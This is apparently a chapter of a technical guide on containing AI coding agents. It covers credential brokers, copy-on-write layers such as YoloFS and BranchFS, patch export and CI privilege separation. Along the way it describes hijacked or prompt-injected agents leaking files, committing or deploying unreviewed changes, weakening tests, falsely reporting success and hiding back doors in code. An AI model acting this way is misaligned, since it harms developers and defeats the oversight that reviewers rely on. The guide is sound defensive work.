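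This evidence comes from one company and a few incidents, but it fits what one would expect of new code. Even an established proxy would have let the files through if it allowed every request to Anthropic's API, as Cowork's did. A broker could have stopped the leak by replacing any credential in the request with the user's own, which would have sent the files to the user's account instead of the attacker's.

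A team should therefore use established software for encryption, storage and web traffic, and write as few of its own rules as possible. It should test those rules as an attacker would. For the upgrade, someone should try to push to the main branch, read another repository, publish a package and send the placeholder in the body of a request. All four attempts should fail without revealing a secret.

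### The broker for the upgrade

The broker runs on the developer's laptop, outside the microVM. It starts with only the read-only GitHub token. When the final tests pass, the program that runs them gives the broker the second token, and nothing changes inside the agent's sandbox. The broker accepts pushes only to the upgrade branch.

With Docker Sandboxes, the team could get part of this without writing a broker. Docker can run a command on the host whenever it needs a secret, and by default it caches the result for 55 minutes. If the command requests a new scoped GitHub token each time, that default would fit within GitHub's one-hour limit. The team should restrict the secret to this sandbox and rely on GitHub's rules to protect the main branch.

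The package manager reaches the registry through the broker, at a local address. The broker signs its own request to fetch the package from the AWS storage bucket, so the AWS credentials stay outside the sandbox. The broker serves only package searches and downloads.

The staging database needs no broker if the tests use a temporary database. The temporary database's password can be in an ordinary variable, since it protects only invented records. If some tests must run on staging, the broker needs to handle the database's protocol and should log in with an account restricted to test data.

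The deployment key should stay with the release system, not the broker. The release system uses the key only after a colleague has reviewed and merged the change. If the broker had it, a hijacked agent could ask for a deployment that looked like any other.

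## Holding file changes in a copy-on-write layer until they are approved

A broker keeps credentials away from the agent, but the agent still has to change files, and some of its changes will be wrong. If it works directly in the developer's folder, one bad command can destroy a morning's work that hasn't been saved in Git. Copy-on-write storage prevents this by writing each changed file as a new copy and leaving the original intact. The agent's changes can collect in a separate layer until the user commits them, which here means applying them to the real files, not recording a version in Git.

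### Edits, deletions and renames

Suppose the agent changes the version number in `requirements.txt` during the library upgrade, deletes an old workaround called `compat.py`, and renames `client.py` to `api_client.py`. A copy-on-write filesystem shows the agent the real folder and the layer combined into a single folder.

| Action | Real folder | Layer | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | `requirements.txt`, old version | A new copy of `requirements.txt` | The new copy |
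| Deletion | `compat.py` | A marker that hides `compat.py` | No such file |
| Rename | `client.py` | A marker that hides `client.py`, and an entry for `api_client.py` | Only `api_client.py` |

Files the agent hasn't changed come straight from the real folder, so a new layer takes almost no space, however large the project is. The user can reject the work by discarding the layer. If the user accepts it, a program outside the sandbox makes the same three changes to the real folder.

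As Brown explains in *Overlay Filesystem*, OverlayFS, which is part of the Linux kernel, combines a lower folder that stays unchanged with an upper folder that receives the changes. When a program opens a lower file for writing, OverlayFS first copies the whole file to the upper folder, even if the program then writes nothing. Renaming a lower file also copies its contents, so renaming a 10 GB file writes 10 GB. When a program tries to rename a folder, OverlayFS by default returns the same error as for a move between two disks, and programs usually respond by copying everything in the folder.

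OverlayFS also requires the lower folder to stay unchanged while the overlay is in use. Brown warns that the overlay's behaviour is undefined if the developer edits the real files in the meantime. The developer would have to stop work on the project until the agent had finished.

### What the usual tools miss

Many developers use Git to keep an agent's edits separate from their own. A Git worktree is a second working folder for the same repository, with its own branch. Claude Code can create one for each session. The new folder contains only the files Git tracks. Ignored files, including password files such as `.env`, are left out unless the developer lists them for copying. This helps protect secrets but is awkward if the tests need an ignored settings file.

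Worktrees are weak boundaries. They share one `.git` directory with the main folder, so an agent that damages that directory also damages the history the developer would use to recover. Anthropic says Claude Code blocks file edits and Git commands aimed at the main folder, but the tool doesn't track which files a shell command writes, so an ordinary copy command can still overwrite a file there.

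Claude Code can also rewind files to their state before an earlier prompt. Anthropic warns that this undoes edits made with Claude's own file tools but not changes made by shell commands. It usually doesn't undo edits by subagents (agents started by the main one) either. The new library's install script runs from the shell, so rewinding wouldn't undo its changes.

ZFS and Btrfs are filesystems with built-in copy-on-write, and their snapshots preserve a whole section of the disk, including files that Git ignores. Restoring a ZFS snapshot discards everything that has changed since, including the developer's own work, according to OpenZFS's *zfs-rollback.8*. By default, ZFS can restore only the newest snapshot, and going back further destroys the snapshots in between. The Btrfs documentation notes that a snapshot leaves out nested subvolumes, which are separately managed sections inside the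 one the user is saving. Each filesystem's snapshots work only if the disk already uses its format.

| Method | Ignored files | Files outside the project | Effects of a single command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Absent unless copied in, and Git doesn't record their changes | Not covered | Visible only if someone makes a Git commit after each command |
| OverlayFS | Covered | Covered only if the overlay includes them | Mixed with all other changes in the upper folder |
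| ZFS or Btrfs snapshot | Covered | Covered if they are in the same section of the disk | Separable only with a snapshot after each command, and mixed with other programs' changes |

### How YoloFS stores changes

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe YoloFS, a Linux filesystem meant to fill these gaps. They built it after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and named it after "YOLO mode", in which a user lets the agent act without approval. YoloFS sits on top of the whole existing filesystem. Each of the agent's commands runs with YoloFS as its root folder, so every file the command opens, inside or outside the project, goes through it.

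OverlayFS's upper folder has the same structure as the real one, which is why a renamed file needs its own copy. YoloFS avoids the copy by keeping file contents apart from file names. It uses three structures:

- The flat file store is a folder of numbered files that hold new or changed contents.
- The override tree, in the kernel's memory, links each changed path to a numbered file, to an original file (perhaps under its old name) or to nothing.
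- The session journal is a list of every change to the tree. YoloFS only ever adds to it.

For the upgrade, the journal and the tree would look like this in simplified form:

```
journal
  stage   requirements.txt as file 1      before: the original
  delete  compat.py                       before: the original
  rename  client.py to api_client.py      before: the original

override tree
  requirements.txt  ->  file 1 in the store
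  compat.py         ->  nothing
  client.py         ->  nothing
  api_client.py     ->  the original client.py
```

The rename only adds a link, so it takes no longer for a 10 GB file than for a small one.

When the agent finishes, a command-line tool replays the journal and lists the files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. The user can then commit the changes, abort the session or leave everything in the layer for later. To commit the upgrade, the tool puts file 1 in place of `requirements.txt`, deletes `compat.py` and renames the real `client.py`. If the agent swapped the names of two files, the tool moves them through temporary names so neither overwrites the other. Aborting clears the store, the tree and the journal. The journal and the store are on disk, so the tool can rebuild the tree after a crash.

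### Snapshots after each command

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command and gives the agent a summary of what that command changed, because a single list of changes at the end doesn't show which command did the damage.

To take a snapshot, the kernel adds a marker to the journal and increases a generation number by one. Each file in the store carries the number of the generation that created it. If a later command opens the file for writing, YoloFS first makes a new copy and keeps the older version. The journal also records what each path pointed to before a change, so the tool can work out a command's effects from that command's entries alone.

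Suppose the agent installs the new library, takes a snapshot and then runs a cleanup script that unexpectedly deletes the test data. The summary lists the deleted files, and the agent can return to the snapshot. If it does, the tool replays the journal entries that led to the snapshot, builds the corresponding tree and installs it in the kernel. The tool keeps the cleanup script's entries in the journal but adds a marker recording the return, and it ignores those entries when it builds later states.

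Keeping the abandoned entries lets the agent go forward again if going back was a mistake. It also lets the user inspect work the agent has undone, so a hijacked agent can't hide a malicious command by returning to the state before it. Restoring an old snapshot in ZFS destroys this kind of evidence.

Old snapshots don't slow down ordinary file access either, because the kernel keeps only the current tree. With OverlayFS, each snapshot needs another layer, and the system may have to search every layer to find a file. Zhong and colleagues could stack only about 50 layers before the mount command became too long for the kernel to accept.

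### Permission by path

Discarding a layer undoes writes, but it can't take back data that a program has already read. If the library's install script reads the developer's SSH key and sends it out, the thief still has the key even if the user later rejects every file change. YoloFS therefore has to block such a read before it happens.

Its rules apply to paths. A path can have one of five policies: allow, deny, read-only, ask before any access, or ask before writing. A folder's rule covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule applies. For the upgrade, a developer might write:

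```
/usr                       read-only
/home/dev                  ask
/home/dev/service          allow
/home/dev/service/.env     deny
```

The agent can then edit the service's code but can't open its password file, whichever program it uses. A filter on command text can't guarantee this, because an agent blocked from running `cat .env` can open the same file from a short Python script.

When a program tries to open a file covered by an "ask" rule, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access. The user can apply the answer once or save it as a rule, which takes effect at the next access and carries over to later sessions. Docker and bubblewrap fix the agent's view of the files at launch, so showing it another folder normally requires a restart. Loosening a Landlock rule normally requires one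 too.

A request to read one SSH key is easier to judge than a long shell command. In the tests, Codex produced commands of up to 330 characters for simple file operations. Some paths are still hard to judge, because a package manager's settings file may contain both the registry's address and a token. The user must then either expose the token or break the installation. Keeping the token in a broker avoids both problems.

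The defaults also leave gaps. The agent needs no permission inside the project folder, so a secret stored there needs its own "deny" rule. It can also list file names elsewhere on the disk without asking, and those names may reveal something about customers or unreleased products.

### Why the agent can't commit its own changes

The agent can inspect and undo its changes, but it can't commit them, change a rule or answer a permission request. YoloFS enforces these limits by checking the calling program's root folder and rejecting forbidden calls from the agent's side.

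If the agent could commit its own changes, the layer would offer no protection against prompt injection. A planted instruction could include the command to commit, and the damage would reach the real files before anyone reviewed it. The restriction also helps when there is no attacker, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will approve changes based on that misunderstanding, so its approval adds little.

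### Tests with hidden damage and routine work

Zhong and colleagues ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 both times. For comparison, they ran Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini CLI with a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Each run took place in a simulated terminal, where a program answered the permission prompts.

In 11 tasks, a routine command caused damage that its name didn't suggest, such as a linter that deleted source files. The harmful instructions were in a single readable script in three of these tasks, behind a Makefile or a longer chain of scripts in five, and inside a compiled program in three. Another 112 tasks each called for one ordinary operation, such as copying a file or searching a folder, on a path inside the project, outside it or behind a symbolic link.

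| Set-up | 11 tasks with hidden damage | 112 routine tasks: success | User interactions per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent undid the damage in 8; it stayed in the layer in 3 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | Damage in 9; failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

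Nobody told Claude to look for damage, but in the linter task it read in the summary that two files were gone, remarked that "this seems unusual for a linting tool" and returned to the previous snapshot. Codex's result is hard to interpret. Codex asked for approval because its sandbox had blocked the command, and its prompt showed the command but not its effects, so a user might well have approved it.

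In the three tasks that Claude didn't correct, the damage looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which Claude took for normal deployment. An installation script replaced the project's settings and its `.env` file with production defaults, which Claude judged "safe and expected for a dependency installation". In the third task, a tool that purportedly corrected settings files reset them instead. The original files were still intact in all three, so a user could have rejected the changes.

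Zhong and colleagues kept the projects to between 10 and 41 lines of code so that the agent could easily inspect everything. In a real project, a build can change thousands of files, and two deleted source files are easy to miss in a summary that long. The rate of 8 in 11 is therefore probably too optimistic for large projects, although newer models may be better at spotting damage. The original files survived in all 11, which is stronger evidence because it depends on the filesystem, not the model's judgement.

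In the routine tasks, YoloFS caused no interruptions inside the project, while plain Claude Code caused 0.8 per task. Outside the project, the averages were closer, at 0.9 for YoloFS and 1.1 for Claude Code. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from letting the agent edit the project freely, which is tolerable because the edits go to the copy-on-write layer. Codex matched YoloFS's average of 0.4 interruptions per task, but did so by writing directly to the real project files.

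Two features of the method make YoloFS look better. The figure of 0.4 counts only the moments when the agent couldn't continue without the user, so it leaves out the review before the commit. The simulated user also always chose "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again", so the experiment measured how often people would have to answer, not whether they would answer well.

### Several attempts at once with BranchFS

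When the fix for a failing test isn't obvious, an agent may try several at the same time. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) introduces BranchFS, which gives each attempt its own copy-on-write layer, called a branch, over the same folder. The original folder is read-only while branches exist, so the developer can't change it in the meantime.

Suppose the agent tries three versions of the library in three branches. A program in one branch can't see or change the files in another. BranchFS commits the first successful attempt by applying its deletions, copying over its changed files and invalidating the other two branches, whose work is lost. This makes merging unnecessary, but the first attempt to succeed may not be the best. A branch could pass the tests first because the agent weakened them. Wang and Zheng's Python library can instead run all the attempts and commit the one with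 the highest score. Branches can also be nested, with each committing to the one above it.

BranchFS can't combine the results of two branches, so it doesn't suit agents that work on different parts of one project. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that merges agents' non-overlapping edits and can then run a check, such as compiling the code, before changing the real files. If one agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name, the edits don't overlap, but the merged code doesn't compile, so the system stops the commit. A mistake that compiles and passes the tests would still reach the real files.

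If the agent is untrusted, it matters who can commit a branch. Wang and Zheng have proposed a new Linux system call that would let a process inside a branch commit its own work, though they hadn't yet built it. That is reasonable if a trusted program runs the tests and decides whether to commit, but an agent with this power could skip the user's review. Their sandbox, Sandlock, can use BranchFS with the commit controls outside the sandbox. They say the changes can be committed, discarded or kept after the sandboxed command ends.

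BranchFS also has a security gap. A program can bypass the layer by writing through a symbolic link with an absolute path to a file outside the branch, because the link leads to the original file.

### What the layers cost in speed

Zhong and colleagues measured read and write speeds on a server with a 16-core AMD EPYC 7302P processor, 128 GB of memory and a SATA solid-state disk. They read and wrote a 1 GB file already in the layer, using 4 KB requests. The table gives the change in speed compared with Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. "Cached" means the data was already in memory.

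| Operation | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential reads, cached | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Sequential writes | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Random reads, cached | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Random writes | −1% | −12% | −84% |

Another test replayed part of a developer's work on the Linux kernel, with searches, edits and repeated builds. YoloFS was as fast as Ext4 except for 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files at the end. OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS. BranchFS added over two minutes to a 20-second build and then hit a bug that stopped the test.

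BranchFS performed much better in its developers' own measurements. On a machine with an AMD Ryzen 5 5500U laptop processor, 8 GB of memory and a faster kind of disk, Wang and Zheng created a branch in about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing took 0.3 milliseconds for 1 KB of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for 1 MB. Sequential reads ran at 1,655 MB per second, or 7,236 when unmodified files bypassed BranchFS's main program, compared with 8,800 without BranchFS. Writes were slightly faster than without BranchFS, because it doesn't force data onto the disk until the commit.

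The two sets of results are less contradictory than they appear. BranchFS runs as an ordinary program, so the kernel has to pass file requests to it, and each handover takes time. Wang and Zheng read and wrote in 64 KB blocks, which require far fewer handovers for the same amount of data. A compiler that opens thousands of small files is closer to the harder test. BranchFS is therefore a good choice for short attempts that change a few files, but a poor one for building a large project. However, it doesn't need administrator rights or changes to the kernel, whereas YoloFS has to be installed in the kernel.

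### Copying programs that are already running

Restoring earlier files can leave running programs in a state that no longer matches the disk. For example, a test server may have loaded settings that no longer exist there. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that agent tools cause this mismatch when they reset a project with Git, so a sandbox needs to restore files and process memory together.

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) extends copy-on-write to a whole running container. It can fork the container, creating a second one with the same processes, memory, files and internal network connections. It builds on gVisor, whose Sentry already manages all of these in an ordinary program. At the fork, TimeTravelContainer marks every page of memory as shared. When either container first writes to a page, the system gives that container its own copy of those 4 KB. Files also get a separate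 copy only after a change.

The Nvidia researchers tested it on chip-design software, which takes a long time to load and uses a lot of memory. Their servers had two Intel Xeon Platinum 8270 processors and 755 GiB of memory. For one chip, copying a session of the design program Innovus the usual way, by saving it and loading it into a new process, took 86.5 seconds, while a fork took 1.03 seconds. For a larger chip, the time fell from 185.7 to 3.0 seconds.

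Six sessions on the smaller chip needed 25.1 GB of memory as independent copies and 7.5 GB just after forking. Once the sessions had done different work, the independent copies needed 27.9 GB and the forked sessions 12.2 GB. On the larger chip, sharing saved 72% of the memory at first but only 34% in the end, because the sessions had changed more of it.

In a second program, which checks a chip's layout for errors, ten rounds of checking ran about twice as fast on small designs and 8 to 9.7 times as fast on large ones. The time for one series of checks fell from 23.7 hours to 2.5.

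These tests replayed fixed sequences of tool calls without a language model, so they leave out the time an agent spends waiting for its model. Most coding projects also start much faster than Innovus. Guo and colleagues expect similar benefits for software projects with running servers and databases, which is plausible but untested. In the library upgrade, the agent could load the test database once and fork the container for each version it wants to try. This would save little time if loading takes five seconds, but if it takes ten minutes, the agent could test more versions in the same time.

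A fork, like a microVM snapshot, copies any secret or malicious process in memory, so the team should prepare the original container before the agent runs unfamiliar code.

### What going back can't restore

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever wants to restore it must be able to write it back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A private file in a copy-on-write layer can meet all three conditions. A message to a customer fails the third once the customer reads it, even if the sender can delete it.

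Whether a database change can be undone from the sandbox depends on where the database runs. The upgrade's temporary test database is inside the sandbox, so it disappears with the sandbox, and TimeTravelContainer could return it to an earlier state. The staging database is on another machine, so neither a layer in the sandbox nor deleting the sandbox can restore its rows. They can't undo comments on the code host or changes to cloud servers either.

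Even a successful restore can destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file that another person had edited afterwards. Putting back the saved file erased the later edit. Restoring only files that nobody had edited since the agent did avoided this but left the agent's edit in place. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's when the two were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. They found the same problem in a small SQLite database, where deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had since added. These were small, artificial tests, but they show that returning to the starting state isn't always what the user wants. Committing a layer has the reverse risk, because it can overwrite a file that the developer has edited in the meantime.

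Restoring an agent's own memory can make it repeat an action. If the harness runs inside the sandbox and the team restores the whole sandbox to a point before the agent opened its pull request, the agent has no record of opening it and may open another. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep working across sessions, describes such duplicates, including repeated payments, as a known failure. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back. A broker that permits only one pull request would stop the second, provided it keeps its count outside the sandbox.

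One way to reduce these problems is to delay outside actions as well as file changes. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds messages and other outside effects until it has checked the whole task, then releases them when the task commits. This suits a pull request, which nobody needs before the work is finished. It doesn't help when the agent needs an answer to continue, such as when it requests a package from the registry. The system also can't take back a message after releasing it.

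The final weakness is that the person approving the changes may miss a harmful one. The user sees much the same list of files that Claude saw in the three tasks it got wrong, and replaced settings may look just as normal to someone in a hurry. The list is also often too long to read, and in the Linux kernel test it would have covered more than 100,000 files. The user can make the review more useful by committing only source files and discarding anything a build can regenerate. Deleted files and changes outside the project are worth checking first, because there are usually few of them and an upgrade seldom needs any. A back door inside a plausible edit can still get past this check, and the colleague who later reviews the code may miss it too.

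### File changes in the upgrade

In the library upgrade, the microVM and the fresh clone already protect the developer's files, but the clone has no way to undo one command without losing the rest of the work.

YoloFS could provide this if the microVM runs a suitable Linux kernel, such as those that come with Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04. It adds about 2,700 lines of new kernel code, but inside the microVM a bug in that code would endanger the sandbox's kernel, not the host's. However, Docker gives its agents administrator rights inside the sandbox, and an agent with those rights could probably read the disk without going through YoloFS. The team should therefore use YoloFS in the sandbox to recover from mistakes, and rely on the microVM, the egress proxy and the broker to protect against attacks.

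YoloFS is more valuable to a developer who runs the agent directly on a Linux machine, where the layer may be the only protection for uncommitted work. The agent should then run without administrator rights and with a "deny" rule for every folder that holds keys. YoloFS controls only files, so this developer still needs a network allowlist. The developer should also check that the harness's own file tools go through the layer. In the published tests, agents were told to use shell commands, so the results provide little evidence about those tools.

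## Moving the agent's work from the sandbox to the main codebase

The microVM, the allowlist and the broker limit what the agent can do during the upgrade, but not what its code can do afterwards. If a colleague runs the new version's tests on a laptop, the agent's code can use that colleague's files and logins. In production, it has the web service's access to customer data. Containment ends when a trusted program runs something the agent wrote or another agent follows it as an instruction.

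### Output that takes effect outside the sandbox

| What the agent writes | What acts on it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The service, the tests and colleagues' machines | Whenever someone runs it |
| Build scripts | The build system and developers | At each build |
| Editor settings | The editor | Sometimes as soon as someone opens the folder |
| Git hooks | Git | When someone commits, pushes or switches branches |
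| Dependency files | The package manager | At the next installation |
| Test configuration | The test program | Before the first test runs |
| Instruction files | Later agents | At the start of each session |

Reviewers usually read the source code. Other files, such as dependency files, test configuration and agent instructions, are easier to overlook because they are short and look routine. Yet one changed line in a dependency file can bring in thousands of lines of code that nobody on the team has read. Even without an attacker, an overeager agent might change the test configuration so that a failing test no longer runs, or write a mistaken rule into an instruction file that every later agent reads.

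### Extracting a patch

The safest thing to take out of the sandbox is a patch, a text file that lists the lines added to and removed from each file. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes this step for agents that run on GitHub's servers. When the agent finishes, the system exports its Git commits as a patch. A separate job with write permission fetches the latest main branch, applies the patch to a new branch and opens the pull request. If someone else has changed the same lines in the meantime, the job applies the patch to the version the agent started from, and a person resolves the conflict.

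A patch leaves behind everything Git doesn't track, such as installed packages, ignored files and the contents of the `.git` folder, where Git looks for hooks by default. The developer should create the patch inside the sandbox and copy only the patch out. Running Git on the host in the agent's copy of the repository is risky because a repository's Git configuration can specify programs for Git to run.

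The export program, which tests the patch, should also push it. If the agent pushed its own branch through the broker after the tests passed, it could push code the program hadn't tested. The second GitHub token, which allows pushing, can therefore stay with the export program, and the agent never needs it.

By default, GitHub's system refuses patches that touch more than 100 files or exceed 1,024 KB. It opens each pull request as a draft, and the agent can't change that setting. The size limits keep the patch readable, but a back door may need only a few lines.

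Suppose the upgrade produces this patch:

```
changed   requirements.txt           new version of the library
deleted   compat.py
renamed   client.py to api_client.py, with 14 changed lines
changed   tests/test_client.py
added     .vscode/tasks.json
```

The first four entries make sense for an upgrade. The last one is a settings file for the Visual Studio Code editor, and the developer didn't ask for it.

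### Refusing protected paths

Anthropic's sandbox runtime protects a short list of paths by default, and the list is a good starting point for a team's own policy.

| Path the agent can't write to | Reason to protect it |
|---|---|
| `.git/hooks` | Git runs these scripts automatically |
| `.git/config` | It can name programs for Git to start |
| `.mcp.json` | It lists tool servers for Claude Code |
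| `.claude/commands` and `.claude/agents` | They contain instructions for later sessions |
| Shell start-up files | Each new terminal runs them |

According to Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, the fixed list also covers editor configuration. A user can lift the restriction on `.git/config`, a file that some Git commands need to change.

The list covers the project's top folder reliably. On macOS, the runtime checks each write as it happens, so the rules also apply to folders inside the project and to repositories the agent creates during the session. On Linux, it sets the list once, at launch, after only a shallow search for nested copies, so Anthropic advises Linux users to review whatever an unattended session has created.

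To run inside the runtime, Claude Code also needs write access to its configuration folder, `~/.claude`. If the agent can change the settings there, it can add hooks, permission rules or tool servers that take effect outside the sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code. The user has to block writes to those settings files with a separate rule that overrides the wider permission.

The runtime can't protect source code, build scripts or dependency files, because the agent has to edit them, but a second check can apply stricter rules to the finished patch. GitHub's list of protected files includes dependency files, agents' instruction files, the file that names required reviewers, and every top-level folder whose name begins with a dot. It also includes common documentation such as `README.md`, because agents often read it as context. A team can have the system refuse a patch that touches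 these files, or turn it into an issue so that a person decides whether to apply it.

For the upgrade, this check catches `.vscode/tasks.json`, but it also catches `requirements.txt`, which every upgrade of a Python library has to change. The team could exempt `requirements.txt`, but the agent could then add any package to it. It would be better for the export program to edit that file after the developer confirms the package names and versions. The agent's patch would then contain only code and tests.

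Lists of forbidden paths tend to leave something out. GitHub's documentation doesn't name Makefiles, for example, although many projects use them to start builds and tests. The system also accepts a list of allowed files and refuses a patch that touches any others. For the upgrade, the team could allow the service's Python files and its tests. This blocks kinds of settings file that nobody thought to forbid, but it can't detect a harmful change in a permitted file.

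### Project settings and the trust prompt

A file can also take effect before anyone decides to use the agent's work, as happened with the start-up flaw in Claude Code. A repository's `.claude/settings.json` file can define hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs at certain moments. Anthropic explains that a developer who had cloned a repository just to review a pull request could trigger a stranger's hook by starting Claude Code there.

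Claude Code now reads these settings only after the user accepts the folder. Anthropic advises other builders to treat opening a project and loading its configuration like a request from the internet.

The new order protects a developer who opens an unfamiliar repository and answers "no". It helps much less with the upgrade, because the developer will already have accepted the team's own folder, and the agent's branch may change the settings inside it. A user who wants to start work also has a strong reason to answer "yes". Reviewers should therefore read an agent's branch on the code host's website, which displays files without running them, or open it in their own sandbox. Refusing to export settings files protects colleagues who forget to do either.

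### Rebuilding and testing without secrets

The export program next applies the patch to a clean copy of the main branch in a fresh sandbox without tokens, installs the packages, builds the service and runs the tests.

A clean rebuild catches work that succeeded only because of something in the agent's sandbox, such as a package the agent installed by hand. It also catches an agent that falsely reports success, and it removes the effect of an altered compiler. The team should never release a compiled program from the agent's sandbox, because nobody can easily check that it matches the source. A rebuild doesn't catch a back door in the source code, because that code builds normally.

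Tests catch broken behaviour that somebody thought to check for. In the upgrade, they should reveal that the new library returns dates in a different format if an existing test covers dates. They are much weaker against an author who is trying to get harmful code past them. That author can write code that misbehaves only on an input no test contains, or weaken the tests. The code under test also usually runs in the same process as the test program, so hostile code could interfere with the result.

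Running the main branch's original tests against the new code makes weakened tests easier to spot, but it can produce false alarms. For example, the old `test_client.py` will fail because it imports `client.py`, which the agent has renamed. The export program can run the unchanged tests and list the changed ones for a person to read.

### Why build systems raise an agent's privileges

Most teams use an automated continuous integration (CI) system to build and test each proposed change. Goel calls these systems "privilege amplification" mechanisms, because a script in the agent's changes can run there with credentials the agent lacks. The build logs may also contain tokens, which an agent can obtain if it can read the logs.

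On GitHub, workflow files list the jobs to run and the events that start them. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* distinguishes two similar events. For a pull request from a fork (a copy of the repository under someone else's account), the `pull_request` event gives the job a read-only token and withholds other secrets. The `pull_request_target` event provides secrets and can provide a token with write access. Using `pull_request_target` is safe as long as the job uses only files from the main branch. If the job downloads the proposed code and runs its build script, tests or configuration, that code runs with access to the repository's secrets.

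GitHub has made this mistake harder to make. In June, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of its standard download step, which blocks common forms of the mistake. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public repositories would block the event unless a policy allowed it.

Neither change helps with the upgrade. The new default doesn't apply to private repositories, and the download step checks only code from forks. The agent's branch is in the team's own repository, where GitHub treats the agent's pushes like a colleague's. The team has to set up its own separation by running untrusted code in one job and deploying in another.

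| | Test job | Deployment job |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | When a pull request opens or changes | After a merge into the main branch |
| Code it runs | The agent's, before review | Only merged code |
| GitHub token | Read-only | Only the permissions a release needs |
| Other credentials | None | A temporary cloud login |
| Machine | New for each run, with no route to internal systems | Separate from the test job's machine |

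The deployment job shouldn't use compiled files or caches from the test job, because the agent's code could have altered them. GitHub also advises treating files from the unprivileged job as untrusted when splitting workflows this way. The deployment job can read a test report as data, but it should rebuild the release from the merged source.

The agent must not be able to rewrite the rules for these jobs. With `pull_request`, GitHub uses the workflow file from the proposed change, so an agent that can edit the file can ask for more access. Refusing changes under `.github` at export prevents this. GitHub also requires an app to have a special permission before it can push changes to workflow files. The team should not give that permission to the app it created for the upgrade.

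Secrets need the same separation. GitHub (2026) acknowledged that secrets available to a whole repository or organization are difficult to use safely. Production credentials are better kept in a deployment environment, which the team can restrict to the main branch. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), this restriction blocks `pull_request` runs, which count as the pull request's temporary merge, but allows `pull_request_target` runs, which count as the main branch. A team that still uses `pull_request_target` should check whether any job it triggers can reach production.

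By default, workflows don't run on changes made by Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent, until a person has looked at the changes and clicked a button. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this approval step to get test results sooner (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or read its secrets. Turning the step off is reasonable if every workflow that starts on a pull request is as limited as the test job above.

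Teams that use other agents can get a similar gate from rules that GitHub (2026) introduced in June. The rules determine which people and apps may start workflows, so a team can let an app push code without letting it run the build system. For the upgrade, the team would let the app's pull request start only the test job.

### Reviewing code from a possible adversary

Code reviewers normally assume that the author is honest but makes mistakes, so they often approve a change if they can follow the general idea and find no bugs. If the agent may be hostile, reviewers also have to ask why each change is there and send back anything the task doesn't explain.

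An upgrade is well suited to this kind of review because the migration guide lists the expected changes. The reviewer can match each of the 14 changed lines in `api_client.py` to an entry in the guide. If the guide lists a renamed function and the patch also changes how the service checks passwords, the reviewer should reject the password change, even if it looks like an improvement. The reviewer should read the patch before the agent's description of it, because a good explanation can make an odd change seem natural.

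Reviewers are good at noticing changes that don't belong, but they are less reliable when the harmful part looks ordinary, such as a comparison that is wrong at only one value, or depends on two files that appear far apart in the patch. When a patch renames files and also changes a few lines of code, splitting it into two pull requests would help, because the first would contain no altered lines and the second only those few.

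Two results from 2026 are reasons to be cautious about relying on review, though neither comes from a study of pull requests. Anthropic found that users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts, though most of those actions were presumably harmless. In the YoloFS tests, Claude let some damage through because it looked like a normal part of the job. A reviewer with time to read a short patch may do better than those users or Claude did. But the YoloFS tasks only made the damaging command look harmless, and a deliberate attacker would also try to make the code look harmless.

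A second model can read the patch too. In GitHub's *Threat Detection*, this model receives the patch and the purpose of the workflow, and reports any prompt injection, leaked secret or malicious change it finds. If it finds one, the system blocks all the agent's proposed changes. The extra model call costs little and may catch something a tired colleague would miss. However, the second model reads text the first one wrote, so a prompt injection could affect both. It should have no tools or credentials, and its approval shouldn't replace a person's.

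### Merging and deploying

A review protects the main branch only if GitHub refuses to merge without it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that successfully requesting a review doesn't prove that the repository requires a person's approval. The team has to set that requirement in the branch's protection rules.

GitHub's *About protected branches* describes several settings that matter for the upgrade:

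- GitHub can cancel an approval when the patch changes afterwards. Without this, the agent could add code to a pull request that a colleague had already approved.
- A required check passes if its result is "successful", "skipped" or "neutral". The team should make sure that nothing in the agent's patch can cause the test job to be skipped.
- Anyone with write permission, including an app, can report a check's result. The team should accept the test result only from the app that runs the build system.
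- Administrators are exempt from the rules unless the team includes them.

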